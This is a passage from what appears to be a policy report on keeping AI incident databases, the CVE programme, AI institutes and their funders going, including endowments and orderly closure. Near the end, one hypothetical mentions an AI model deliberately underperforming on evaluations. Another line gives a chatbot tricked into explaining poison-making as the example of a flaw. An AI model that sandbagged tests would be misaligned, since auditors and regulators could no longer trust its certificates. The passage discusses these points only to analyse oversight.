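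GPAI kept its name when it joined the OECD. In the GPAI declaration, ministers brought OECD members and GPAI countries together "on equal footing", with the OECD's Recommendation on AI as the shared basis. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes a council, a plenary and a steering group, supported by OECD staff. The merged body soon began approving documents, including a common framework for reporting AI incidents on 13 December 2024, according to OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Like WS-I, GPAI joined an organisation already familiar with its work, but it now also depends on the OECD's priorities and budget.

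### Whether adoption preserves a definition or freezes it

The AI Incident Database's definitions contributed to the OECD's framework for AI incidents. The OECD first published its own terms in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), which separates incidents, where an AI system leads to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could. The framework that followed has 29 criteria for describing an incident and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws.

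Two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, then took up the subject. In March 2026 ETSI published *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1*, a general framework, and Part 2, a common container for reports. NIST, the American standards agency, describes a working draft, ISO/IEC 25870, that turns the OECD framework into an ISO standard. The draft sets out the minimum information needed to describe an incident but not how the surrounding reporting system should work.

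The definition of an incident has already changed along the way. The database counts near harm as an incident, but the OECD would class it as a hazard. A researcher who added up incidents from both sources would therefore be including near harm from one and not the other.

The ETSI and ISO versions could also diverge. ETSI's comes from its work on AI security, while ISO's draft builds on risk management standards. OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* warns that the OECD framework lacks information that security teams need, such as details for handling deliberate attacks. McGregor adds that forcing either community's methods on the other slows adoption.

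If the AI Incident Database closed tomorrow, these documents would preserve much of its editors' early thinking, but not their ability to revise it. McGregor writes that after eight years the database "still constantly refines" its criteria for admitting incidents. Its editors can revise their guide in an afternoon, but an ISO revision needs agreement among many national bodies and usually takes years. Laws and official guidance make changes harder still. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) reports that the EU wants its own incident monitoring to align with the OECD framework.

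When a larger body adopts a standard, the wording survives, but it will not change unless someone has the job of revising it. The WS-I profiles did little visible harm by staying the same, because they described particular versions of an ageing technology. An AI definition that stays the same could do more harm. Suppose a standard incident form has one field for "the AI system involved", and incidents later start to arise when several companies' agents interact. People filing reports would name one agent and leave out the rest, so regulators would see separate faults instead of a common cause.

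The best protection is to standardise the parts that change slowly and keep the rest in a document that is easier to update. ISO could fix the basic fields, such as the date, the harm and the evidence. A separate guide, with a version number and a named maintenance agency, could contain the list of harm types and the rulings on difficult cases. Each report should state which version it follows, so that later readers can tell whether a change in the data reflects new rules or real events. The standard should also let several databases issue incident numbers, because relying on a single registry would repeat UDDI's mistake.

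## Depending on one government

When GPAI joined the OECD, it became part of an organisation that dozens of governments fund. Many public records, by contrast, depend on one government, and a change of policy or an unsigned contract can stop them. In April 2025, the system that assigns numbers to the world's software flaws nearly stopped this way. A month later, an American agency retired its record of the country's costliest weather disasters. Both records are still growing, though a nonprofit now maintains the disaster record.

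### The CVE contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2024-43573 for a Windows bug that Microsoft fixed in 2024. With a shared number, a software company and a hospital can be sure they mean the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations assign the numbers. MITRE, an American nonprofit research organisation, runs the programme, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

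On 15 April 2025, MITRE's vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the project had been awarded about $40 million the previous year. MITRE said the existing list would stay online but would get no new entries. At the rate of new flaws in 2026, a one-month gap would leave nearly 8,000 flaws without a CVE number.

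CISA extended the contract that night by using an option already in it. The extension was for 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

The two organisations explained the scare differently. MITRE said it had "identified incremental funding". CISA's Hartman said in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there was never a funding problem, only "a contract administration issue". If he is right, a reserve fund would not have helped, because the money was available but the paperwork was late. The scare was apparently not the first, since several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had previously been in doubt until the last minute.

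On 16 April, members of the CVE Board announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work without relying on a single government. They did not say who would pay for it. Its website was less than a day old and held only a press release, and a KrebsOnSecurity reader worried that it didn't look like MITRE's site. It wasn't MITRE's, but the reader was right to be careful, since an impostor could have put up the same page. The foundation had experienced people behind it, but it had no agreement to take over MITRE's systems, so it could not have stepped in as operator the next morning.

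### After the eleven months

The extension was due to run out in March 2026. The minutes of the CVE Board (2026) for 21 January record an assurance that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond it. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the programme had apparently become a protected item in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said the programme used to compete for leftover money. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

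Outsiders can't check how secure the arrangement is. MITRE has refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, citing legal protections, and a freedom of information request was still unanswered in March. The account of the protected budget item rests on unnamed sources and on Allor's understanding of what changed. Even if the account is accurate, a later budget could remove the protection.

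CISA still funds the programme, and MITRE still runs it and has the final say over operations. The board mostly advises. Tod Beardsley, a board member who writes for the security company runZero (2026), says CISA cannot appoint members but has outsized influence because it provides the money and holds three of the 24 seats. He also says he is "desperate" for the board to have enough authority to make the operator improve its website and data.

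O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that the CVE programme had published more than 67,000 entries by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, largely because AI helps researchers find flaws faster. CISA has proposed a new framework covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of entries. According to SecurityWeek, it has also argued that the programme should not go private. CISA has committed to keeping the data free and open, which protects existing entries better than it protects the supply of new ones.

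### The European and decentralised alternatives

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has launched its own system for identifying flaws. The agency remains part of the CVE programme, so its system is more a backup than a competitor. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending an EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, to refer to ENISA's identifiers instead of CVE numbers. That would give European companies a legal reason to use ENISA's identifiers even if CVE never fails.

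The Stack covered a decentralised scheme from Luxembourg during the April crisis. In a scheme of this kind, each participating organisation numbers flaws in its own series without asking a central body, so it can continue if any other participant closes. But two organisations can give the same flaw different numbers, which somebody then has to match up.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, took a simpler precaution and reserved blocks of CVE numbers. This would have prevented clashes for a while, but it would not have replaced MITRE's central list, and reserved numbers don't last. In August the CVE Board (2026) agreed to document its existing practice of taking back unused numbers from an organisation that loses its right to assign them, and rejecting those numbers for that year.

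None of these has displaced CVE. Beardsley worries that several competing systems would undo more than 25 years' work on a common one. The partners of an AI incident database could avoid that by keeping their separate number series in reserve in case the main database stopped issuing numbers.

### A proposed law for CVE

CISA has legal authority to run the CVE programme, but no law specifically requires it to, according to a House staffer cited in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency could therefore stop running the programme if it were short of money or staff.

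Amendment 812, a proposed addition to the annual US defence bill, would make running the CVE programme a legal duty. Under the terms Beardsley describes, a board of at most 15 members would govern CVE, with up to seven permanent seats for CISA, NIST and certain senior numbering authorities. CISA's director would appoint the other members after considering recommendations from Congress, industry and researchers, and could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. About half of the first appointees would serve three years and the rest five years. At least five of the first appointees would have to come from the present board. Money from Congress would stay available until spent, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

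These provisions would have helped in April 2025 if the problem was a yearly funding deadline, but they don't oblige Congress to provide any money. The staggered terms would slow a hostile takeover of the board, but the same official fills every rotating seat, so a determined government could replace most members within about five years.

The amendment would also turn an international volunteer effort that the United States pays for into an explicit function of the American government. Beardsley thinks this could drive other countries away, but notes that they cooperate readily with NASA and NOAA. He acknowledges that he may lose his seat under the amendment, but on balance he finds "a lot to like" in it.

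On 30 June 2026 the House voted down the rule for debating the defence bill, so it never reached the amendment. By August the plan was still a proposal. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* that CISA officials told Congress a law could strengthen the programme but warned against rigid rules. Their concern is reasonable because AI is changing the programme so quickly. A law could specify who must run CVE, who may close it and what happens to the data, and leave the format of the entries to the board.

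### The disaster database

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) kept a database of weather and climate disasters since 1980 that each cost at least $1 billion. Adam Smith, who led the work, left the agency in April 2025. In an interview quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), he said he had faced pressure to stop the work. NOAA retired the database in May, citing "evolving priorities, statutory mandates and staffing changes" (FOX Weather, *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central*).

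Climate Central, a nonprofit that communicates climate science, hired Smith and relaunched the database on 22 October. According to Climate Central (2025), it kept the peer-reviewed methods, published the full archive and added data up to June 2025. The first half of that year brought 14 such disasters, which cost $101.4 billion in total. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2026) counts 431 events up to March 2026, which cost more than $3.1 trillion in total.

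The revival was possible because the old database stayed readable online, the methods were already public, and Climate Central could pay for the work. But Smith's move there probably mattered most, since he had led the project for 15 years and knew how to apply the methods to a new hurricane or drought. The case therefore doesn't show whether people new to the project could have revived it, and neither does the AI Incident Database's change of steward.

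The NOAA team had combined public and private data, and Good Morning America reports that organisations outside the government could not get some of it. Climate Central's results could therefore differ from NOAA's even if it used the same methods. Smith also planned to record wildfires individually, whereas NOAA had combined each region's fires for the season. This may be an improvement, but researchers comparing 2026 with 2016 need to know which events the change affects.

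The database also stopped being an official government record. State planners could cite NOAA's figures as the federal government's own, but those who cite Climate Central may have to defend their source to people who regard the nonprofit as an advocacy group, even though the same scientist calculated both sets of figures. No law requires Climate Central to continue the database, and it could lose its donors or, like NOAA, choose other priorities.

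An AI incident database that relies on news reports could probably move as this one did, but a government register that relies on compulsory company reports could not. Even if a nonprofit hired the register's staff, it would have no power to require companies to report.

### The American and British AI institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop ways of testing them. Neither had a founding statute, so each government could change its institute's purpose without a vote in the legislature.

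Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The changes to the American institute went further. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept it within NIST, along with its voluntary testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but gave it more responsibility for assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against foreign regulation. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

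The network that linked these institutes with others abroad began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the European Union as members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In all three cases the organisation kept operating but its priorities changed. Both institutes continued to test models for some of the most serious dangers, so researchers studying weapons or cyberattacks may have noticed little difference, but a researcher who relied on the British institute for work on bias had to look elsewhere. Because no organisation closed, nothing would have triggered a rescue, and a stand-in operator would have had nothing to take over.

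### Changing a policy and losing a record

Elected governments are entitled to make changes like these. Voters can remove a minister who sets bad priorities, but not the staff of an institute that no minister can redirect. People who want to protect an institution because they like its current work should consider whether they would want the same protection for one they thought useless or harmful. Some critics of the disaster database thought NOAA should never have published it, and a government may agree with them.

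A government can change its policy without destroying what earlier officials collected. When NOAA stopped counting disasters, it left the old figures online. Deleting them would have made its decision harder for anyone to check, including the voters it answers to. Quietly editing old test results to fit a new policy would be worse, because readers would not know that anything had changed.

A harder case is when a government stops collecting data that only it can collect. Suppose a law requires companies to report serious AI incidents, and a new government repeals it. The repeal is legitimate, but nobody can later recover reports that companies never wrote. The government should still be able to end the collection after giving a year's notice and a public explanation. That would give researchers time to arrange a voluntary substitute, and opponents time to object, before the gap began.

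The same test applies when a government changes an institute's mandate. The institute shouldn't have to continue work that the government no longer wants. It can drop a subject and say so, with the date, on its old publications, but it should keep those publications at their original addresses and let others continue the tests.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
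|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Officials closing the institution without a vote | The legislature repeals the law or provides no money |
| Multi-year money | A gap at the end of each financial year | A contract lapses, or the next award is smaller |
| Hosting by several governments | Closure by one government | Members disagree, or each waits for another to pay |
| Independent foundation | Sudden changes of public policy | Donors leave, and companies can ignore its requests |
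| Open data | Loss of the existing records | Nobody adds new ones, and confidential records stay closed |

A statute is the best protection for a register that depends on legal powers, such as the EU's list of high-risk AI systems. It means that somebody has to propose closing the register and defend that publicly, though it can't and shouldn't stop a later legislature from changing course. NOAA's mention of "statutory mandates" suggests that agencies short of staff consider what the law requires when choosing what to drop, so a service that no law names is easy to cut.

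Multi-year funding is quicker to arrange, but the CVE case suggests adding a clause for late paperwork, which could extend the contract by six months unless the agency gave notice to end it. American agencies generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't provided, so CISA would have to set aside money for those six months at the start.

Spreading the cost over several governments can help a good deal. Suppose five governments each pay a fifth of the budget, and the institution can survive on three fifths in an emergency, so it can lose two governments but not three. If each has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the formula for five keyholders gives a chance of about 0.9% that three or more withdraw, compared with 10% for an institution that relies on one government. The real benefit would be smaller, because governments may withdraw together if their politics shift in the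 same direction or they all cut spending in the same recession.

A foundation is useful for work that needs no legal powers, such as editing an incident database from public sources, but it should be set up early. If the CVE Foundation had existed in 2024, with MITRE's agreement, a tested copy of the system and a year's funding, the April 2025 deadline would have mattered much less. For public records, open data should come first because it costs little and helps whoever takes over, although it would not have kept new CVE numbers coming.

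### What H.R. 9333 would create

American lawmakers could build some of these protections into a new federal register of AI problems. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. The bill deals mainly with flaws, despite McGregor's hopes for incident reporting.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of an AI system's safety or security policy, even if nobody has suffered harm. A chatbot that can be tricked into explaining how to make a poison has a flaw. If someone uses the explanation to hurt a person, an incident has also occurred.

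This text would require NIST to run a voluntary programme for reporting flaws, in consultation with CISA, and to create a national database or adapt an existing one. NIST could maintain the database itself or choose a university, a research institution or a group of them to do it. For incidents, NIST would only have to try to bring people together to define terms, weigh the costs and consider a voluntary process. NIST would report to Congress on the results three years after the bill became law. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9477, is a separate bill.

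H.R. 9333 gives NIST a duty to have a database, which is more than CISA has for CVE. But it provides no money, names no successor and doesn't require anyone to preserve the entries if the programme ends. If NIST chose a university to run the database, the database would depend on an agreement that could lapse, as MITRE's nearly did. If NIST instead adapted its existing National Vulnerability Database, which relies on CVE numbers, the new database could inherit CVE's problems.

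Congress could fix most of this with a few additions to the bill. It could require NIST to deposit a copy of the public entries with an outside archive every month and to give a year's notice before closing the database. Any agreement with an outside operator should specify who gets the data, the domain name and the right to issue numbers when the agreement ends. Congress could also borrow Amendment 812's rule that money stays available until the programme has spent it. Unpublished reports of unrepaired flaws would need separate terms, which companies should agree to when they submit the reports.

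## Paying for upkeep and for an orderly closure

Even a database that no government can close needs someone to pay its editors and its hosting bill. In January 2026 the AI Incident Database appealed publicly for money because its costs had begun to rise. An institution like this needs enough income to keep working and a much smaller reserve to pay for an orderly closure if that income stops.

### The AI Incident Database's appeal

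In the appeal, McGregor counted over 5,000 incident reports and more than 400,000 active users in 2025, although the database does not advertise. In December, traffic exceeded what its servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. Extra readers, some of whom he suspects are AI agents, add to those costs but pay nothing. Steering automated visitors to the downloadable snapshots might reduce the hosting bill, but he also wants money to add new incidents, maintain the code, improve methods and start new projects.

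Outsiders can't easily tell what this costs. The appeal gives no total, and Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists the database's parent organisation with assets of $1 and an annual income of $1. The Collaborative reports its expenses through a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, which is a charity that receives and accounts for money on behalf of smaller projects. This saves a small nonprofit a lot of paperwork, but it also makes the database depend on one more organisation.

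McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits maintenance, and asks readers to contact him if he is wrong. He may have in mind a pattern that Nesbitt describes, in which a project grows to fit a grant, the grant ends, and the maintainers go back to working evenings and weekends. The funder's logo stays on the page and makes the project look healthy. But foundations sometimes pay for upkeep. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $100,000 for the Collaborative specifically to maintain the database, though a promise of continued funding is harder to get.

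McGregor would rather rely on the governance, risk and compliance industry, which helps businesses follow rules and avoid harm. The database began a one-year sponsorship trial led by Trustible, which sells software for tracking a company's AI systems. Trustible (2026) announced that its customers would see incident reports in the software and get alerts about new incidents involving the vendors, models or uses they had listed.

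### What the sponsors get

Trustible promised to have no role in editorial decisions, including which incidents the editors log and how they evaluate them. The database offers its sponsors direct input, perhaps only on features, but features affect the record too. If a sponsor asked for a field naming the vendor of each system, the sponsor's customers would find it useful, but filling it in would leave the editors less time for incidents involving software that nobody sells, such as a program a government agency wrote for itself.

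A compliance company sells protection, so it benefits when incidents look numerous, alarming and preventable. This gives it the opposite bias to an AI developer's. Some of its customers may also appear in the database. A blind check by outside editors should therefore look for both entries that the staff accepted too readily and ones they wrongly refused.

The first sponsor benefit the database should drop is early access to data, which is valuable only if everyone else has to wait. The database could instead sell convenience, such as a reliable feed and technical help, and release each entry to everyone at once. It could also disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry, as Epoch AI has committed to do, and publish a list of what sponsors asked for and what the editors did about it.

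The first visible result came in August, when *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) described Trustible's method for finding past incidents relevant to a company's plans. For each system in an incident, a language model writes a short statement of what the system was meant to do, written as if nothing had gone wrong yet. It writes a similar statement for the company's planned use, and a program compares the meanings of the two statements. A company about to use a coding tool could then learn of an incident in which a different tool produced unlicensed code. The database's earlier approach needed skilled people to work out each system's goals, which took too long for a small nonprofit.

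Kornilova works for Trustible. According to a note under the article, the company did not sponsor it and the database does not accept paid articles. That is proper disclosure, and nothing in the article suggests that Trustible influenced an incident record. Still, the founder and the lead editor co-wrote a favourable article about a sponsor's product, and a competitor that paid nothing might struggle to get the same treatment.

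The financial result is unknown. Neither the appeal nor Trustible's announcement gives an amount. McGregor called his appeal the first of a series, but no second part had appeared on the AI Incident Database's blog by 11 August.

### When the funder collapses

A grant that ends on schedule at least gives the maintainer a date to plan around. Grantees of the Future Fund, a charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had no such warning. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, while the exchange was collapsing (Fortune, 2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to.

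FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 organisations working on AI, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which cites The New York Times. The AI developer Anthropic received $500 million of this, so the others shared a little over $30 million. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* describes a doctoral student at Cambridge who had to leave his course because his money never came.

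Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it, because American bankruptcy law lets a failed company repay its creditors by reclaiming some payments it made before it collapsed. In February 2023 FTX's new managers asked recipients to return their funds by the end of the month. That October they asked a court for permission to demand records from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit to which FTX had given $6.5 million (crypto.news, *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*). BERI, another safety grantee, returned all its FTX money.

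Effective Ventures, the parent of several charities, paid back the entire $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report* quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that FTX's managers had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits of all kinds without suing any of them. The managers started with the largest donations and decided that the smallest were not worth pursuing. Their deadline for new claims in the United States passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Until then, a grantee could not safely treat the money as its own. One recipient in New Zealand commented that he would not be certain until six years had passed.

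Other funders rescued some of the grantees. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for funding and, in addition to its grants to organisations, recommended $753,162 to help individuals change careers. This support also made the field more dependent on one foundation.

The grantees also changed their arrangements. In *EV updates*, the charity Effective Ventures reported that it now checks donors more rigorously and has more lawyers. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations over one to two years, so that a legal claim against one would no longer threaten them all.

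Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, lost two of its three biggest funders. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes Lightcone as saying that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it even though, as far as Lightcone knew, most of the foundation's AI safety staff thought LessWrong well worth funding. Pollock guesses that the main donor was worried about his reputation after FTX. If so, a grantee can lose its grant even when most of the funder's own experts support it.

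Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* asked the wider community for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months. The organisation rents out a conference venue, but the venue earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million, so it could not fund the organisation's other projects. Those projects, including the forum, used another $1.7 million, and the organisation also had to make a $1 million interest payment left over from 2024. Donors therefore had to cover about $3.1 million.

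### How much depends on one foundation

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each of the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. The estimates add up to about $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million, or 72%. These figures are rough because some of the money may be counted twice and Coefficient Giving's total includes only published grants.

That share may be falling. The bulletin's forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving out of a total of about $1.8 billion, or 56%. This looks too high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving will give away about $2 billion across all causes this year, roughly half of it to global health charities. If $500 million of the rest went to AI safety and other funders gave as much as forecast, its share would be about 39%.

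The newer money also has a drawback, because much of it depends on the value of AI companies. The bulletin forecasts $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and owns a large stake in OpenAI. According to TNW, much of the philanthropy expected in the next few years would come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fell sharply, there would be less money for checking AI companies just when the companies were under the most pressure to cut corners. Institutions can add to this risk by holding AI stocks themselves. Epoch AI's diversified portfolio, for example, includes semiconductor and AI stocks.

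In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) argues that a field depends too much on one funder if nobody else could become a grantee's main supporter when that funder leaves. He recalls strategy meetings in which charities asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledges that he would benefit if wealthy donors spread their money around, because he advises them and runs a fund.

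He also gives a good argument against his own position. When several funders can act alone, the people running a harmful project need to convince only the most enthusiastic one. This worry is serious for risky research but much less so for the upkeep of a public record, where the more likely problem is that each funder waits for another to pay.

### Who can stop the money

| Source | Who can stop it | What they can demand |
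|---|---|---|
| Grant | One programme officer, or the donor behind the foundation | Reports, new projects, sometimes a seat as an observer |
| Membership fees | Members, one at a time or all together in a recession | Votes, and a say over criteria |
| Sponsorship | The sponsor's marketing budget | Publicity, early data, convenient features |
| Levy on regulated firms | The legislature or regulator | Public accounts, and work within a legal mandate |
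| Endowment | The trustees, or a long fall in the markets | Very little once the donor has paid |

Grants can bring influence even when the funder asks for no favours. The AI Incident Database's *About* page thanks Kit Harris, who observed the board and gave strategic advice as a grant adviser. Membership fees suit a standards body, whose members need its work, but they are a poor choice for an incident database if its members are the companies that appear in it.

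A levy is the best source of funding for an audit body or a compulsory model registry, because a company that dislikes a finding cannot stop paying. The levy can also be tiny. If the firms covered have a combined revenue of $100 billion, $5 per $1 million of revenue would fund an institution that costs $500,000 a year. The regulator should base the levy on revenue and never on the number of incidents, which would give companies a financial reason to fight every entry. Legislatures are unlikely to create a levy for a private database, so the AI Incident Database will need a mixture of grants and sponsors. It should be able to pay one editor and the hosting bill even after losing its largest funder.

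### What an endowment would cost

An endowment is a sum that an institution invests permanently, spending only part of the return. If the institution is to last indefinitely, it needs:

capital = yearly cost / (real return − real cost growth)

Suppose an incident database costs $500,000 a year to run and its investments earn a real (after-inflation) return of 3.5% a year. If its costs rise only with inflation, it needs an endowment of $500,000 / 0.035, or about $14.3 million. If they grow 2% a year faster than inflation, because wages rise or there are more incidents to record, it needs $500,000 / (0.035 − 0.02), or about $33.3 million.

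The second figure is so much larger because the fund has to grow as fast as the costs. In the first year, the $33.3 million earns about $1.17 million and the database costs $500,000. The remaining $667,000 stays in the fund, which grows by the 2% it needs to keep up. If costs grow as fast as the investments, no endowment can cover them indefinitely.

Small changes in the assumptions change the result a lot. With a return of 3% instead of 3.5%, the $33.3 million becomes $50 million. But even if the $14.3 million fund lost 30% in its first year and then earned 3.5% every year, it could still pay the flat costs for about another 32 years.

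These sums are large for an incident database but not for the field. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The main objection to an endowment is that nobody can withdraw it if the editors become careless or the database stops being useful. A donor could instead pay for five years in advance, which takes about $2.3 million with the same return and 2% cost growth, and review the work before paying for another five.

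### A reserve for closing

A closure reserve pays only for ending the work properly. For the same hypothetical database, it might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| One editor for six months, to decide pending cases and write up the rules | $45,000 |
| One engineer for three months, to make the final export and a simple read-only site | $35,000 |
| Hosting the read-only site for ten years | $20,000 |
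| Lawyer, for transfers and contracts | $20,000 |
| Restricted archive, for confidential reports | $15,000 |
| Final accounts and dissolving the nonprofit | $10,000 |
| Deleting sensitive data, with an outside check | $4,000 |
| Domain name for 20 years | $1,000 |
| Allowance for surprises (20%) | $30,000 |
| Total | $180,000 |

This is about 1.3% of the smaller endowment. The database could build up the reserve in just over seven years by saving 5% of its yearly budget, but it might fail before then, so its first large funder should pay for the reserve at the start. ICANN once required new domain registries to arrange similar cover before they opened.

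The reserve has to be out of the maintainer's reach, because a board that cannot pay its staff next month will be tempted to spend it on one more month of normal work. An outside trustee could hold it in escrow and release it when the board votes to close or a stated trigger occurs, such as having less than six months' funding left. The FTX case also suggests raising the reserve from more than one donor, in case one donor's creditors reclaim that donor's contribution, and not keeping it with a fiscal sponsor whose own failure could tie it up.

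### Closing in order

Papers with Code closed without warning, and the companies behind the UDDI registry gave users about four weeks. A year is more reasonable for a database that other organisations have built into their products:

1. **Twelve months before the end**, the maintainers announce the date, the reasons and who will take over each duty. They write directly to the largest dependents.
2. **Over the next nine months**, they agree transfers. One organisation might take over new reports, another the definitions and a third the archive.
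3. **Three months before the end**, they stop accepting reports and send people to the new recipient. The editors decide the remaining cases or mark them as undecided.
4. **On the last day**, they freeze the records and publish the final export, with the editors' guide, the list of merged incidents and a digest of each file. Two archives restore their copies and confirm that they work.
5. **For at least two years**, the site stays online in read-only form, with the last date of coverage on every page.
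6. **After that**, each incident's old address leads to the same incident in the archive. A link to the archive's home page is not enough. Someone keeps renewing the domain.
7. **Once the archives and recipients have confirmed that they hold what they need**, the maintainers delete passwords, private correspondence and any confidential reports that they had no permission to transfer. An outsider checks the deletion, and the maintainers publish a list of the kinds of data they destroyed.

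If legal duties or a reporter's terms require earlier deletion, the maintainers should follow those instead of waiting for the last step.

Programs that use the database need particular care because their users may not notice that it has closed. Trustible's customers, for example, expect an alert when a relevant incident appears, so they could take a lack of alerts to mean that no relevant incidents have occurred. Kornilova and colleagues warn that even while the database is active, finding no matching incident doesn't show that there is no risk. After the database closes, its feed should return a clear message saying so, and software that cannot read the message should fail visibly.

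### When an institution should close

Some institutions should close even if they have money. An evaluation registry, for example, may contain only tests that every new model passes, or a better-funded body may do the same work with more access. Keeping the registry open uses money and scarce editors, and readers may keep citing it out of habit.

Loss of competence is a stronger reason to stop. Suppose an audit body's three best evaluators leave for AI developers, and the remaining staff can run the old tests but can't tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming on them. Its certificates look the same as before, so each new one could mislead a regulator. The body should stop issuing certificates immediately and arrange for others to recheck recent ones, even if it hopes to hire replacements later.

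People may also close an institution too early. Companies whose incidents are listed in a database have an interest in calling it obsolete. A compulsory government register could appear to replace it, but if the government keeps the reports confidential, the public would know less than before. Experienced editors and regular contributors are also hard to bring back once they have left. Before closing the institution, the board should ask whether the replacement covers the same harms, publishes its records and has already worked for at least a year.

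A fixed end date makes somebody ask these questions while there is still time to act on the answers. Suppose an incident database's charter runs to the end of 2031. During 2030, outside reviewers check whether people still use its new entries, whether its editors decide a blind sample of cases consistently, and whether anyone else now does the job better. The reviewers publish their recommendation, and a board with no members from companies listed in the database decides by December whether to renew the charter. If it does, the database gets another five years. If not, the staff have all of 2031 to close it.

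Good staff may leave as an end date approaches, and a hostile funder could use the renewal to demand favours. Deciding on renewal a year ahead reduces the risk of losing staff, and having several funders reduces the leverage of any one of them. The charter also needs an automatic six-month extension, like the one suggested for the CVE contract, in case the board fails to decide in time.
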